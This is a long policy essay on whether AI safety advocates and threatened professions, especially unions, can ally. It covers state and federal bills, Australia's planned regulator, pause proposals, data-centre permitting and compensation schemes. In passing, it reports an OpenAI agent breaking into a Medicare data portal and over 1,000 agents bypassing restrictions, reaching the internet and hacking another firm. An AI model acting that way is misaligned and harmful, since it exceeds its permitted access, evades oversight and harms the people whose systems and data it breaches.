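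Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. They dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The final version kept the 72-hour deadline. It also added an office to oversee developers within the state's Department of Financial Services; California has no such office.

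There is little evidence that any threatened profession campaigned for the RAISE Act or resisted these cuts. Earlier the same month, Hochul had signed two laws that SAG-AFTRA supported, one on replicas of dead performers and one requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. In New York, as in California the year before, performers got rules about their own work while the governor weakened or rejected a frontier safety bill.

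The Act became weaker for reasons other than the professions' absence. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Hochul wanted New York's rules to match California's, which makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states. Trump's executive order, issued while she was still deciding, gave her another reason to avoid standing out. A letter from Broadway actors would probably not have outweighed these pressures, but it might have made removing the ban on releasing dangerous models more awkward.

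### The Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act was the first of these measures to make unions choose between a frontier safety law and the state laws they wanted to keep. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have required AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that auditors would have examined the leading developers twice a year.

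The federal draft was stronger on catastrophic risk than California's SB 53, which requires no audits and fines developers up to $1 million per violation. The draft set fines of up to $1 million per day, and state attorneys general could also have enforced its rules.

In exchange, the draft would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Its sponsors said states could still regulate how people use or deploy AI. Trahan's office acknowledged that the freeze would override AB 2013, the training-data law that voice actors had asked Newsom to sign in 2024, and said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

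The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union immediately rejected the draft with a "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. They called it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense and complained that it blocked responsible state laws. They did not mention the audits or catastrophic risk. This is understandable, since the draft covered developers and left most companies that use AI outside its direct scope, as PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) pointed out. It would have done little to restrict an employer that replaced teachers with software.

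AI safety groups objected to the freeze too, but were more sympathetic to the rest of the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, according to Roll Call. However, he argued that the draft fell short and that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His organisation ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state.

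Both sides signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter of 18 June to congressional leaders. The Alliance for Secure AI was a signatory, as were SEIU, teachers, voice actors, songwriters, composers and the western branch of the Writers Guild. The signatories said the audit provisions were worth considering separately, but refused to accept preemption in exchange for them. They also pointed out that even with the audits, the draft would not have required any company to make its product safe or keep a dangerous product off the market.

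Their main argument was that states cannot regulate what a model does without affecting how companies develop it. Suppose a state forbids AI systems from explaining how to build a biological weapon. This looks like a rule about deployment, because a company could try to comply by adding a filter that blocks dangerous answers. But filters can fail, and the reliable way to comply is to train the model to refuse, which is part of development. A company could therefore argue in court that the freeze overrides the state's rule. Even if the company eventually lost, the cost of the case might stop an attorney general from bringing it.

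This argument is convincing for a law on dangerous capabilities, and Trahan's office had already conceded the point about training data. The signatories also feared for laws on digital replicas, such as the ELVIS Act, but the argument is weaker there. Those laws mostly govern people who make or distribute an imitation of someone, so a court could quite easily treat them as rules about use.

Unions and safety groups thus agreed about the freeze but had somewhat different aims. If Obernolte and Trahan had removed it, safety groups would probably have supported the audits, while many unions might have had little interest in them. If they had kept the freeze and made the safety rules much stricter, some safety groups might have accepted the bargain, but voice actors would still have lost AB 2013. The signatories of the June letter said they might accept preemption in return for far stronger federal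 protections in each area it covered. A union would count creators' rights among those areas, but a safety group might accept a deal that didn't protect them.

Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), a letter from a month earlier, asked for federal AI legislation that put workers' rights and livelihoods first and left states free to go further. Labour organisations led the effort, but Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute, all known for their work on AI safety, also signed. It did not ask Congress to have frontier models tested for catastrophic risks. The safety groups were supporting labour's priorities, much as SAG-AFTRA had supported theirs in 2024.

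Several groups besides unions opposed the draft. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry and civil society as well as labour. In July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that drew on the draft and proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Eleven AI bills got through committee that summer, including one with outside audits and incident reporting, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

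The unions obstructed a draft that would have brought audits to the whole country. Organisations whose main concern is catastrophic risk opposed the same draft for much the same stated reason, so it would be unfair to blame the unions' opposition on protectionism. Whether they were right depends on what states would otherwise do during the three-year freeze. If no state were to go beyond SB 53, the country has lost audits and gained nothing, but if one or two large states pass stronger laws, resisting the freeze may prove worthwhile. Three years is also a very long time in AI, and Congress might not update its rules when the models change.

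### What unions fought for in California in 2026

Unions have put far more effort into rules on how employers use AI than into laws on the most powerful models. The AFL-CIO began a national campaign, the Workers First Initiative, in autumn 2025, and California's labour federation followed with its "most ambitious AI agenda to date", according to Maritime Trades Department's *Federation*. Around Labor Day 2026, California unions urged Governor Newsom to sign protections against AI in the workplace (CBS News, *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*, 2026).

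Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the previous year's bill on automated dismissals, feared that people would lose their jobs or be demoted "without sufficient cause", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Newsom vetoed that bill, and in September 2026 he also vetoed the nurses' bill on overruling hospital software, though he signed the milder AB 1979. Unions often failed to persuade him even on the subjects they cared about most, so a bigger campaign for SB 1047 might not have saved it.

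These bills do almost nothing about catastrophic risk. A manager's review of an automated dismissal, for example, would not reveal whether the underlying model could help design a pathogen. The Maritime Trades Department, part of the AFL-CIO, describes labour's demands as "AI safety measures", so a legislator who hears that unions support AI safety has to ask which measures they mean.

Olson's argument about collective action helps explain why unions choose these priorities. A rule on automated dismissal mostly benefits employees, and a union can tell its members that their dues paid for it. Preventing an engineered pandemic benefits everyone, so the union's members would pay for the whole campaign and receive a tiny share of the benefit. SAG-AFTRA could afford a letter and some videos in 2024, but an annual campaign with paid lobbyists would be harder to justify to an actor struggling to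 qualify for health insurance.

Ordinary workers could still make frontier safety laws more effective once those laws pass. SB 53 allows any member of the public to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that results in injury. A warehouse worker or nurse may well be the first to see one. Unions could teach their members to recognise and report these incidents at little cost, much as miners' safety committees look for hazards underground.

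### Australia's AI regulator

Australian unions have asked for a regulator more consistently than American unions have supported frontier safety laws. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that forthcoming legislation would include mandatory protections against AI's risks and a dedicated regulator to enforce them. The Australian Council of Trade Unions, the country's main union federation, said in *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation* that it had campaigned for such protections since 2024. It wants them in place before any company trains frontier models in Australia, with penalties large enough to matter to those companies.

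The federation argued that AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves, and it also cited job losses. Qantas had announced on the same day that it would cut and outsource 850 jobs as it made more use of AI, and two banks and the design company Canva had also dismissed staff. Checking whether AI systems are secure would not save the jobs at Qantas, so the federation's members may be disappointed if the new regulator does only that.

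Unions have unusually good access to this Labor government, because the party grew out of the union movement and many unions are still affiliated to it. But their campaign alone had not been enough. In December 2025, more than a year after the campaign began, the government published a national AI plan that set aside earlier proposals for mandatory rules and relied mainly on existing laws.

The government's position changed after an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach is therefore a more likely cause of his decision than the unions' earlier work, and the federation itself cited it as evidence that regulation was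 necessary. The unions' work probably still helped, because governments that suddenly want to act tend to adopt proposals their allies have already made. The effect on frontier models will depend on the legislation, including whether the regulator can inspect models before release or only punish companies after something goes wrong.

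## Could AI safety advocates and threatened professions form a lasting alliance?

Unions and AI safety groups have signed the same letters when both opposed a bill. A lasting alliance would require each side to support the other on questions where its own members had little to gain. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, examined whether safety advocates should form one in early 2025, just after AI companies released the first agents that could do some office tasks by themselves.

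### Leicht's three options

Safety advocates could side with the workers and firms that AI threatens. Some advocates want AI development to slow down so that research on controlling it can catch up, and angry workers might supply the popular movement they need. If voters then turned against a government close to the technology companies, advocates who had joined the workers early could get their ideas into the winning side's programme. But the alliance might lead officials who favour the technology, such as President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, to stop believing that safety rules are compatible with progress.

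AI safety advocates could instead side with the disruptors, the people driving the change. Many advocates expect AI to bring enormous benefits if nothing goes badly wrong, so they have more in common with AI developers than with people who think the technology is hype. In 2025 the disruptors also had influence with the American government, and advocates who won them over might get safety rules without first winning an election. But if job losses later drove that government from office, its successor might discard the safety rules along with everything else its opponents had supported.

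Advocates could avoid both kinds of backlash by staying out of the dispute and offering the same technical proposals to everyone. Leicht doubts that this would work for measures that require politicians to give something up, such as a slowdown or a large international body. Politicians may not bother to pass them if they serve neither side's goals. Opponents may also stop believing that other safety organisations are neutral once a few campaign openly with unions.

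Leicht did not choose between these options, but he expected neutrality to become harder. Voters notice job losses, care deeply about them, and are used to hearing politicians promise to prevent them. He therefore thought jobs could crowd other AI issues, including catastrophic risk, out of politics.

Besides doubting that workers would resist automation soon, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the politics of automation was trivial compared with the arrival of AI that could outperform people at everything. Leicht called that view dangerously mistaken, because politics will affect how fast such systems arrive and which safeguards are feasible. Leicht is right that politics still matters when the risk is huge. But Mowshowitz's objection matters for timing, because an alliance that takes a decade to build will come too late if such systems are only two or three years away.

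Leicht also addressed timing in his later work, writing in his newsletter *Threading the Needle* in July 2025 that AI's effects on jobs "will look normal before they look existential", which makes it hard to develop policy at the right moment. By 2026 he was more worried about who would lead an alliance. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, he observed that labour and environmental groups "have bigger lobbies and bigger constituencies than catastrophic risks", so they would usually prevail when the allies' aims conflicted. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he argued that pausing AI development would not work but that a coordinated slowdown might.

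### The argument that slowing AI at work buys time

Advocates who favour siding with threatened workers can make their case in four steps:

1. Threatened professions bring votes and money.
2. They want AI slowed.
3. Slowing the use of AI slows its development.
4. Slower development is safer.

If all four claims were true, safety advocates would have a reason to support almost any limit on AI at work, even one they considered protectionist, because each would give them some more time.

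Threatened professions bring votes and money, though the industry has plenty of money too. Transformer reported that one political group, Innovation Council Action, planned to spend more than $100 million on Republican candidates in the 2026 midterm elections. The most impressive votes against AI have come from people who live near data centres. Voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the midterms (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). These voters were acting as neighbours and electricity customers, and no professional association can promise their support.

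It is less clear whether the professions want AI slowed. Surveys suggest that workers who worry about new technology want to slow it, but that many exposed workers don't worry. Union leaders sound more hostile. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reported that Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous" at an event with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026. But Shawn Fain, who leads the car workers' union, asked for a fair share of the profits and has been pressing for a 32-hour week. The Teamsters want a human safety driver in every robotaxi. Companies could meet all these demands without slowing their development of more powerful models.

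Some unions have endorsed a much stronger demand than anything in SB 53. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026) named the AFL-CIO and SAG-AFTRA among the backers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which called in March 2026 for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But signing a declaration requires little of a union, so its support is better judged by what it does when a vote on AI affects its members' work.

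### Would limits on use slow development?

Limits on AI at work could slow development by reducing what developers earn, but a developer does not have to cut its research to match its sales while investors are willing to cover the shortfall. Suppose a developer loses $3 billion a year because many states ban AI from giving legal and medical advice. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single funding round in spring 2026, enough to cover such a loss for about 40 years.

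Investors, however, expect to get their money back. The same funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, which makes sense only if AI eventually brings in vast revenue, presumably in large part from work that professionals do now. If most rich countries reserved most professional work for people, and investors expected those laws to last, investors would put up less money and developers would have to train smaller models. Lost revenue could therefore restrain developers, but only if the restrictions were far broader than Illinois's ban on AI therapy or any other that exists.

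Most practice restrictions also leave training untouched. They apply when a model answers a client and do not affect how large the model is or whether anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities. In the short run, they might even help a developer's researchers, who could run experiments on chips no longer needed to serve customers.

Practice restrictions also don't protect the jobs that matter most for slowing AI development. AI speeds up its own development most when it does the work of programmers and AI researchers, and neither group needs a license to work. A company barred from selling legal advice can still use its best model to design the next one.

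Restricting what developers need for training would work better. Large models require data centres and a great deal of electricity, so halting data centre construction would slow development directly, at least until developers found sites abroad. But a halt would put safety advocates in conflict with some of the most powerful unions in America, whose members build the centres.

### Is slower development safer?

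More time could make AI safer if people used it well. Researchers could learn to detect deception in today's models before companies build more capable ones, and legislators could pass rules before they need them. But within a day of Bernie Sanders publishing a call for a pause in September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked "Pause to do what?" and argued that a pause could increase the risk of an AI takeover, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026).

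A pause could backfire in at least two ways. Chips and training methods might keep improving during it, so that the first model afterwards was far more capable than any researchers had studied. The most careful developers might also comply while careless ones, or those in other countries, carried on. A slowdown would largely avoid both problems if it covered all the leading developers and specified what they had to demonstrate before continuing.

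Practice restrictions are a very poorly coordinated way to slow AI. Nevada bans one thing and Illinois another, and neither state chose its rule with AI training in mind. Safety advocates who support such a rule only to gain time would use up credibility for a delay that may be close to zero. They might still have reason to ally with the professions, because a union could use its votes to support a safety law in exchange for something else it wants. That bargain does not depend on slowing AI, but each side has to trust the other to keep its promise.

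### The case for putting work first

An alliance would need less bargaining if AI safety already included protecting people's work. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that it does. They cite a study that found job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. In their view, firms rushed from tools that assist people to tools that replace them before anyone had worked out how society would adapt.

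They see some logic in slowing AI down, but their argument does not depend on it. They warn that efforts to slow progress often just move it elsewhere and tend to get mixed up with geopolitical motives. They would rather help workers adapt. They want support for displaced workers, payment for creators, and for developers to disclose their training data and add a hidden, software-detectable mark to AI-generated content.

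They answer the objection that AI safety should deal only with catastrophes by arguing that a catastrophe can build up gradually. They borrow the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, and "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it can no longer cope. Falling incomes, polarisation and poorer education could be harms of this kind. They also argue that people are bad at judging long-term catastrophic risks, so a field should not be built on those judgements alone.

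The distinction is useful because a country with mass unemployment and little trust in its government would probably handle a dangerous AI system badly. The point about poor judgement is weaker, since it counts equally against forecasts that job losses will cascade into catastrophe. Even if both kinds of risk are real, whether work should come first depends on how likely each one is, how bad it would be and how far extra effort would reduce it. Hazra and colleagues do not make that comparison.

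One of the paper's recommendations would divide the proposed allies. To weaken the largest companies, it calls for researchers to focus on open AI, including "open weights", which means publishing the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone can run it. The added competition could help workers and small firms. But a developer cannot recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards, so many people who worry about biological weapons want the most capable models kept closed. A safety organisation that accepted almost everything else in the paper could still have to oppose this recommendation.

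### Would jobs crowd out catastrophic risk?

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a long-standing worry in the AI safety community that taking up everyday concerns, such as those of workers, could push catastrophic risk out of legislation altogether. The article argues that those concerns may be what gets catastrophic risk discussed in the first place.

Politicians' language gives some support to the fear. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez launched a bill in spring 2026 to halt data centre construction, Sanders talked at length about AI escaping human control, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. The difference had no practical effect that day because both supported the same bill, but it would matter a great deal if Congress offered to pass the parts about electricity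 and drop the parts about control.

An alliance could also damage advocates' credibility. In a coalition of bootleggers and Baptists, the Baptists contribute their reputation for sincerity. A biosecurity researcher who tells legislators that a ban on AI legal advice will help prevent a pandemic may find them less willing to listen when she asks for tests of a model's biological knowledge. She can avoid this by supporting the ban only if she thinks it is good for clients, and by giving that as her reason.

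The labour side also mistrusts AI safety advocates. Transformer reported that Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety organisations of "coziness around AI development". Many people in AI safety have worked at AI companies or hope to influence them from inside, which looks suspicious to a union negotiating with employers who are those companies' customers. *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, an article in Understanding AI, expresses doubt that safety experts, parents, workers and opponents of data centres can unite, because they disagree about what the threat is.

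There is still a serious argument for trying to form an alliance. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer thought the data-centre bill was badly designed, but suggested that populist anger may be the only way to get existential risk any attention in American politics. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that job loss is the event most likely to mobilise the public, but warns that everyone would be in trouble if AI safety became a cause of the left alone. Focusing on jobs may help avoid that, since the conservative senator Josh Hawley and the moderate Democrat Mark Warner have jointly proposed a law to track job losses from AI.

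Crowding out is most likely when one bill has to serve everybody, because negotiators can trade one part for another. SB 53 was a separate bill about catastrophic risk, and it passed without the professions as allies. Advocates could protect their priorities by keeping such bills separate and supporting workers' bills on their own merits. That gives up some of the advantage of an alliance, but it prevents either side from trading away the other's provisions in the final week of negotiations.

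### Unions that gain from AI

Organised labour could not join an alliance as a single bloc, because some of its members earn their living from AI's expansion. Private spending on non-residential construction in the United States, excluding data centres, was nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*. Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of the sector's growth that month. Electricians whose work is usually intermittent therefore have a reason to support AI, regardless of its effect on lawyers. The electricians' union branch in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices.

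The AI industry has sought the support of construction unions. North America's Building Trades Unions, a group of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 and, in April, a labour agreement for a large data centre in Michigan. Its member unions have fought proposals in several states to block new data centres. Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* reported that building trades unions and businesses formed a coalition in October to promote what they called "common-sense" regulation of data centres.

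The American Federation of Teachers works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, spoke at the April event with Sanders, where she asked Congress to make sure that people, not chatbots, stay in charge of society. She later said her union does not support a national halt to data centres. These positions are consistent if she wants teachers to control how schools use AI, but they do not show that she wants to slow AI down.

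Other unions object. An official of the Virginia electricians' branch wrote in *The New York Times* that the public should accept data centres. Tyler Turner, president of the office workers' union, replied in *The Guardian* that labour should unite against them because of the technology they make possible. Clerical staff are among the workers most exposed to AI, so Turner's members would lose jobs partly because of what the electricians are building. The largest nurses' union is also hostile to the technology companies.

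The AFL-CIO has both sorts of union among its members, which helps to explain why its demands concern how employers use AI. At its convention in June 2026, leaders attacked surveillance, digital replicas and discriminatory algorithms under a banner reading "AI should work for us", Axios reported. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts branch, said she and others did not support a halt to data centres, which she thought companies could build responsibly. Nurses and electricians agree on rules for the software employers use, but they would split over a limit on how many powerful models companies can train.

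### The Affordability and Jobs Act

In late 2026 Congress forced unions to take sides with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up federal permits for power stations, pipelines, transmission lines and data centres. The Act shortens environmental reviews and limits how long opponents have to challenge a project in court (McIntosh, 2026, *Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform*). It hardly mentions AI models, but Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, called it "very much a data center bill" because electricity is the biggest obstacle to new AI data centres.

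The Senate passed the American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, and the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December. Nearly all Republicans voted for it and most Democrats voted against it. President Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

The AFL-CIO and the building trades supported the Act. The Boilermakers Union (2026) celebrated the jobs the Act would create for skilled tradespeople. The electricians' union had not endorsed the bill by early October, according to Heatmap's *The Crucial Hardhat Union That Has Yet to Endorse the Permitting Bill* (2026), but did so before the final vote. The largest teachers' union, the National Education Association, opposed the Act, as did unions of dockworkers and flight attendants. The nurses' union also opposed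 it, according to *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026), an article on a climate campaigning site.

Opponents of the Act had different reasons for objecting. The dockworkers' union complained in its letter to the House that communities would have less time to object and that developers could build data centres on public land (ILWU 2026). Sara Nelson, the flight attendants' president, wrote that the Act would let "trillion-dollar corporations" override local people, and noted that the AI lobby was among the Act's biggest supporters. Neither letter mentioned the dangers of powerful models. Several public employees' unions also opposed the Act, which Johnson writes threatens tens of thousands of federal jobs. Some of those unions may therefore have been protecting their members' incomes, as the boilermakers were.

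The Act does give residents something in return, by directing federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid improvements they require. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, reported an estimate, cited by one of the bill's authors, that data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under the previous rules. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, dismissed these protections as "token" in its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) and called the Act a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. The institute also complained that the Act takes away some of the few powers that states, towns and tribes have over technology companies.

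In 2025 Leicht suggested that politicians who feared job losses might withdraw the easy permits and energy projects that help AI grow. Congress did the reverse, with the support of the country's largest union federation, whose president had called the AI race reckless eight months earlier. This is discouraging for those who hope labour will slow AI development. It matters less to safety advocates who want developers to test their models but do not mind rapid data centre construction, since the Act leaves these advocates as free as before to seek a testing law.

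### Sanders's call for a pause

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has tried harder than any other politician to combine workers' fears with the fear of losing control of AI. His bill with Ocasio-Cortez would ban new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity bills. The bill has almost no chance of becoming law. Transformer criticised it for not defining "safe" or "effective", which leaves it unclear what a developer would have to do to get the ban lifted. The bill would control exports to stop development from moving abroad, but includes no plan for reaching an international treaty.

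Sanders's later appeals relied less on jobs. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*, he asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August to pause development, and quoted their own safety promises. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) based his argument on an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents bypassed the company's restrictions, reached the internet and hacked another firm. In an early December speech, he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and that he wanted legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

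Union leaders have willingly appeared beside Sanders, but most have not adopted his central demand, a halt to data centres. Lynch and Weingarten both rejected it, and the AFL-CIO then backed the Act that will speed up data centre construction. Sanders gets people who would never attend an AI safety conference to listen to concerns about catastrophic risk, but he has not yet shown that unions will give up construction jobs to reduce that risk. Transformer also questioned whether safety concerns would remain part of left-wing populism once Ocasio-Cortez took over as its leader.

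### Compensation instead of restriction

If the professions mainly fear for their incomes, governments could protect those incomes directly and leave clients free to use AI. Some unions have long preferred this approach. About 75 years ago, when machines were taking over assembly lines, the Congress of Industrial Organizations (later merged into the AFL-CIO) said it had "never been known as an organization that sought to halt technical developments". It wanted a say in how employers introduced machines, a share of the gains and support for people who lost their jobs (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026, *Solidarity Insurance for AI*).

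In 1960, the ILWU, the union for dockworkers on the American west coast, agreed to let employers bring in labour-saving machinery. In return, employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years to fund early retirement and guarantee the pay of registered workers. The union won these terms because it could close the ports. The money went to existing dockworkers and did little for young people who might have worked on the docks later.

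The proposals for AI fall into three groups. The first, stronger bargaining rights, would let workers negotiate over AI themselves. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, which the Economic Policy Institute published with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups in November 2026, recommends the PRO Act, a long-stalled federal bill that would make it easier to form unions. Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* offers the 2023 writers' strike as a model but overstates what the writers won. Their contract requires studios to tell writers, but not the public, when material they give them was generated by AI, and it does not stop studios from generating scripts. Bargaining also requires an employer, so it would not help a freelance illustrator or a lawyer who runs her own practice.

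Unemployment insurance covers more people, but suits displaced experts badly. If a state pays half of a worker's former wage, up to $500 a week, a bookkeeper who earned $900 gets half of it, but a lawyer who earned $3,000 gets only a sixth. Freelancers usually cannot claim at all. Neither can graduates who have not found a first job, because the insurance covers people who lost one. A wage subsidy or a public training post would help them more.

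Hertel-Fernandez proposes letting unions run benefits for workers who lose their jobs. Under his "Solidarity Insurance", a worker could choose between the state's fund and one run by a certified union or other workers' organisation. Payroll contributions and federal subsidies would pay for the fund, which would also help her retrain and find work. Belgium, Denmark and Sweden have long had union-run unemployment funds, and union membership there is much higher than in the United States. In a poll for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, at least half of American voters supported the idea after hearing arguments on both sides.

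OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested their own forms of compensation, such as shorter working weeks, public wealth funds and a new tax system, according to Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. The paper asks whether the industry can head off populism by writing the social contract itself. The companies have an interest in offering money if the alternative is legislation that keeps their products out of medicine or legal practice.

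### What compensated workers would do next

Compensation might free professionals to think about safety. A translator with a secure income has no reason to exaggerate a machine's mistakes, and might support a well-designed test even if the machine could pass it. People evidently don't need to fear for their incomes to care about catastrophic risk. SAG-AFTRA campaigned for SB 1047 after winning AI protections from the studios, and the AI lab employees who supported the bill were among the best-paid workers in the country.

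But compensation could just as easily remove their reason to take part. Unions already have little incentive to campaign against catastrophic risk, and members who no longer feel threatened may see no point in paying for any campaign about AI. SAG-AFTRA was absent when California passed SB 53 a year later. The two episodes do not show what caused either result, and no study seems to have tracked which laws a profession supported after it was compensated.

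Money would not satisfy everyone, since surveys by Gallego and colleagues and by Jacobs suggest that some workers would rather keep their work than be paid to give it up. Some professionals would probably take the money and still demand control over who does the work.

Compensating displaced professionals seems more likely to weaken their opposition to AI than to create support for safety laws. Safety advocates who want that support would have to bargain for it, for instance by campaigning for better unemployment insurance in return for unions campaigning for independent testing of powerful models. Union-run benefits would make the deal easier to keep, because a union that pays people after they lose their jobs can still reach them and speak for them.

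The source of displaced workers' compensation could also affect whether they support AI safety laws. Suppose a public wealth fund owns shares in AI companies and pays every displaced worker $10,000 a year from the companies' profits. A safety law that delayed a new model and cut those profits by 5% would cost each recipient $500, and the companies would make sure they knew. Workers who had wanted AI restrained would then have a reason to oppose the law. If the same $10,000 came from general taxation, the law would hardly affect their payments.
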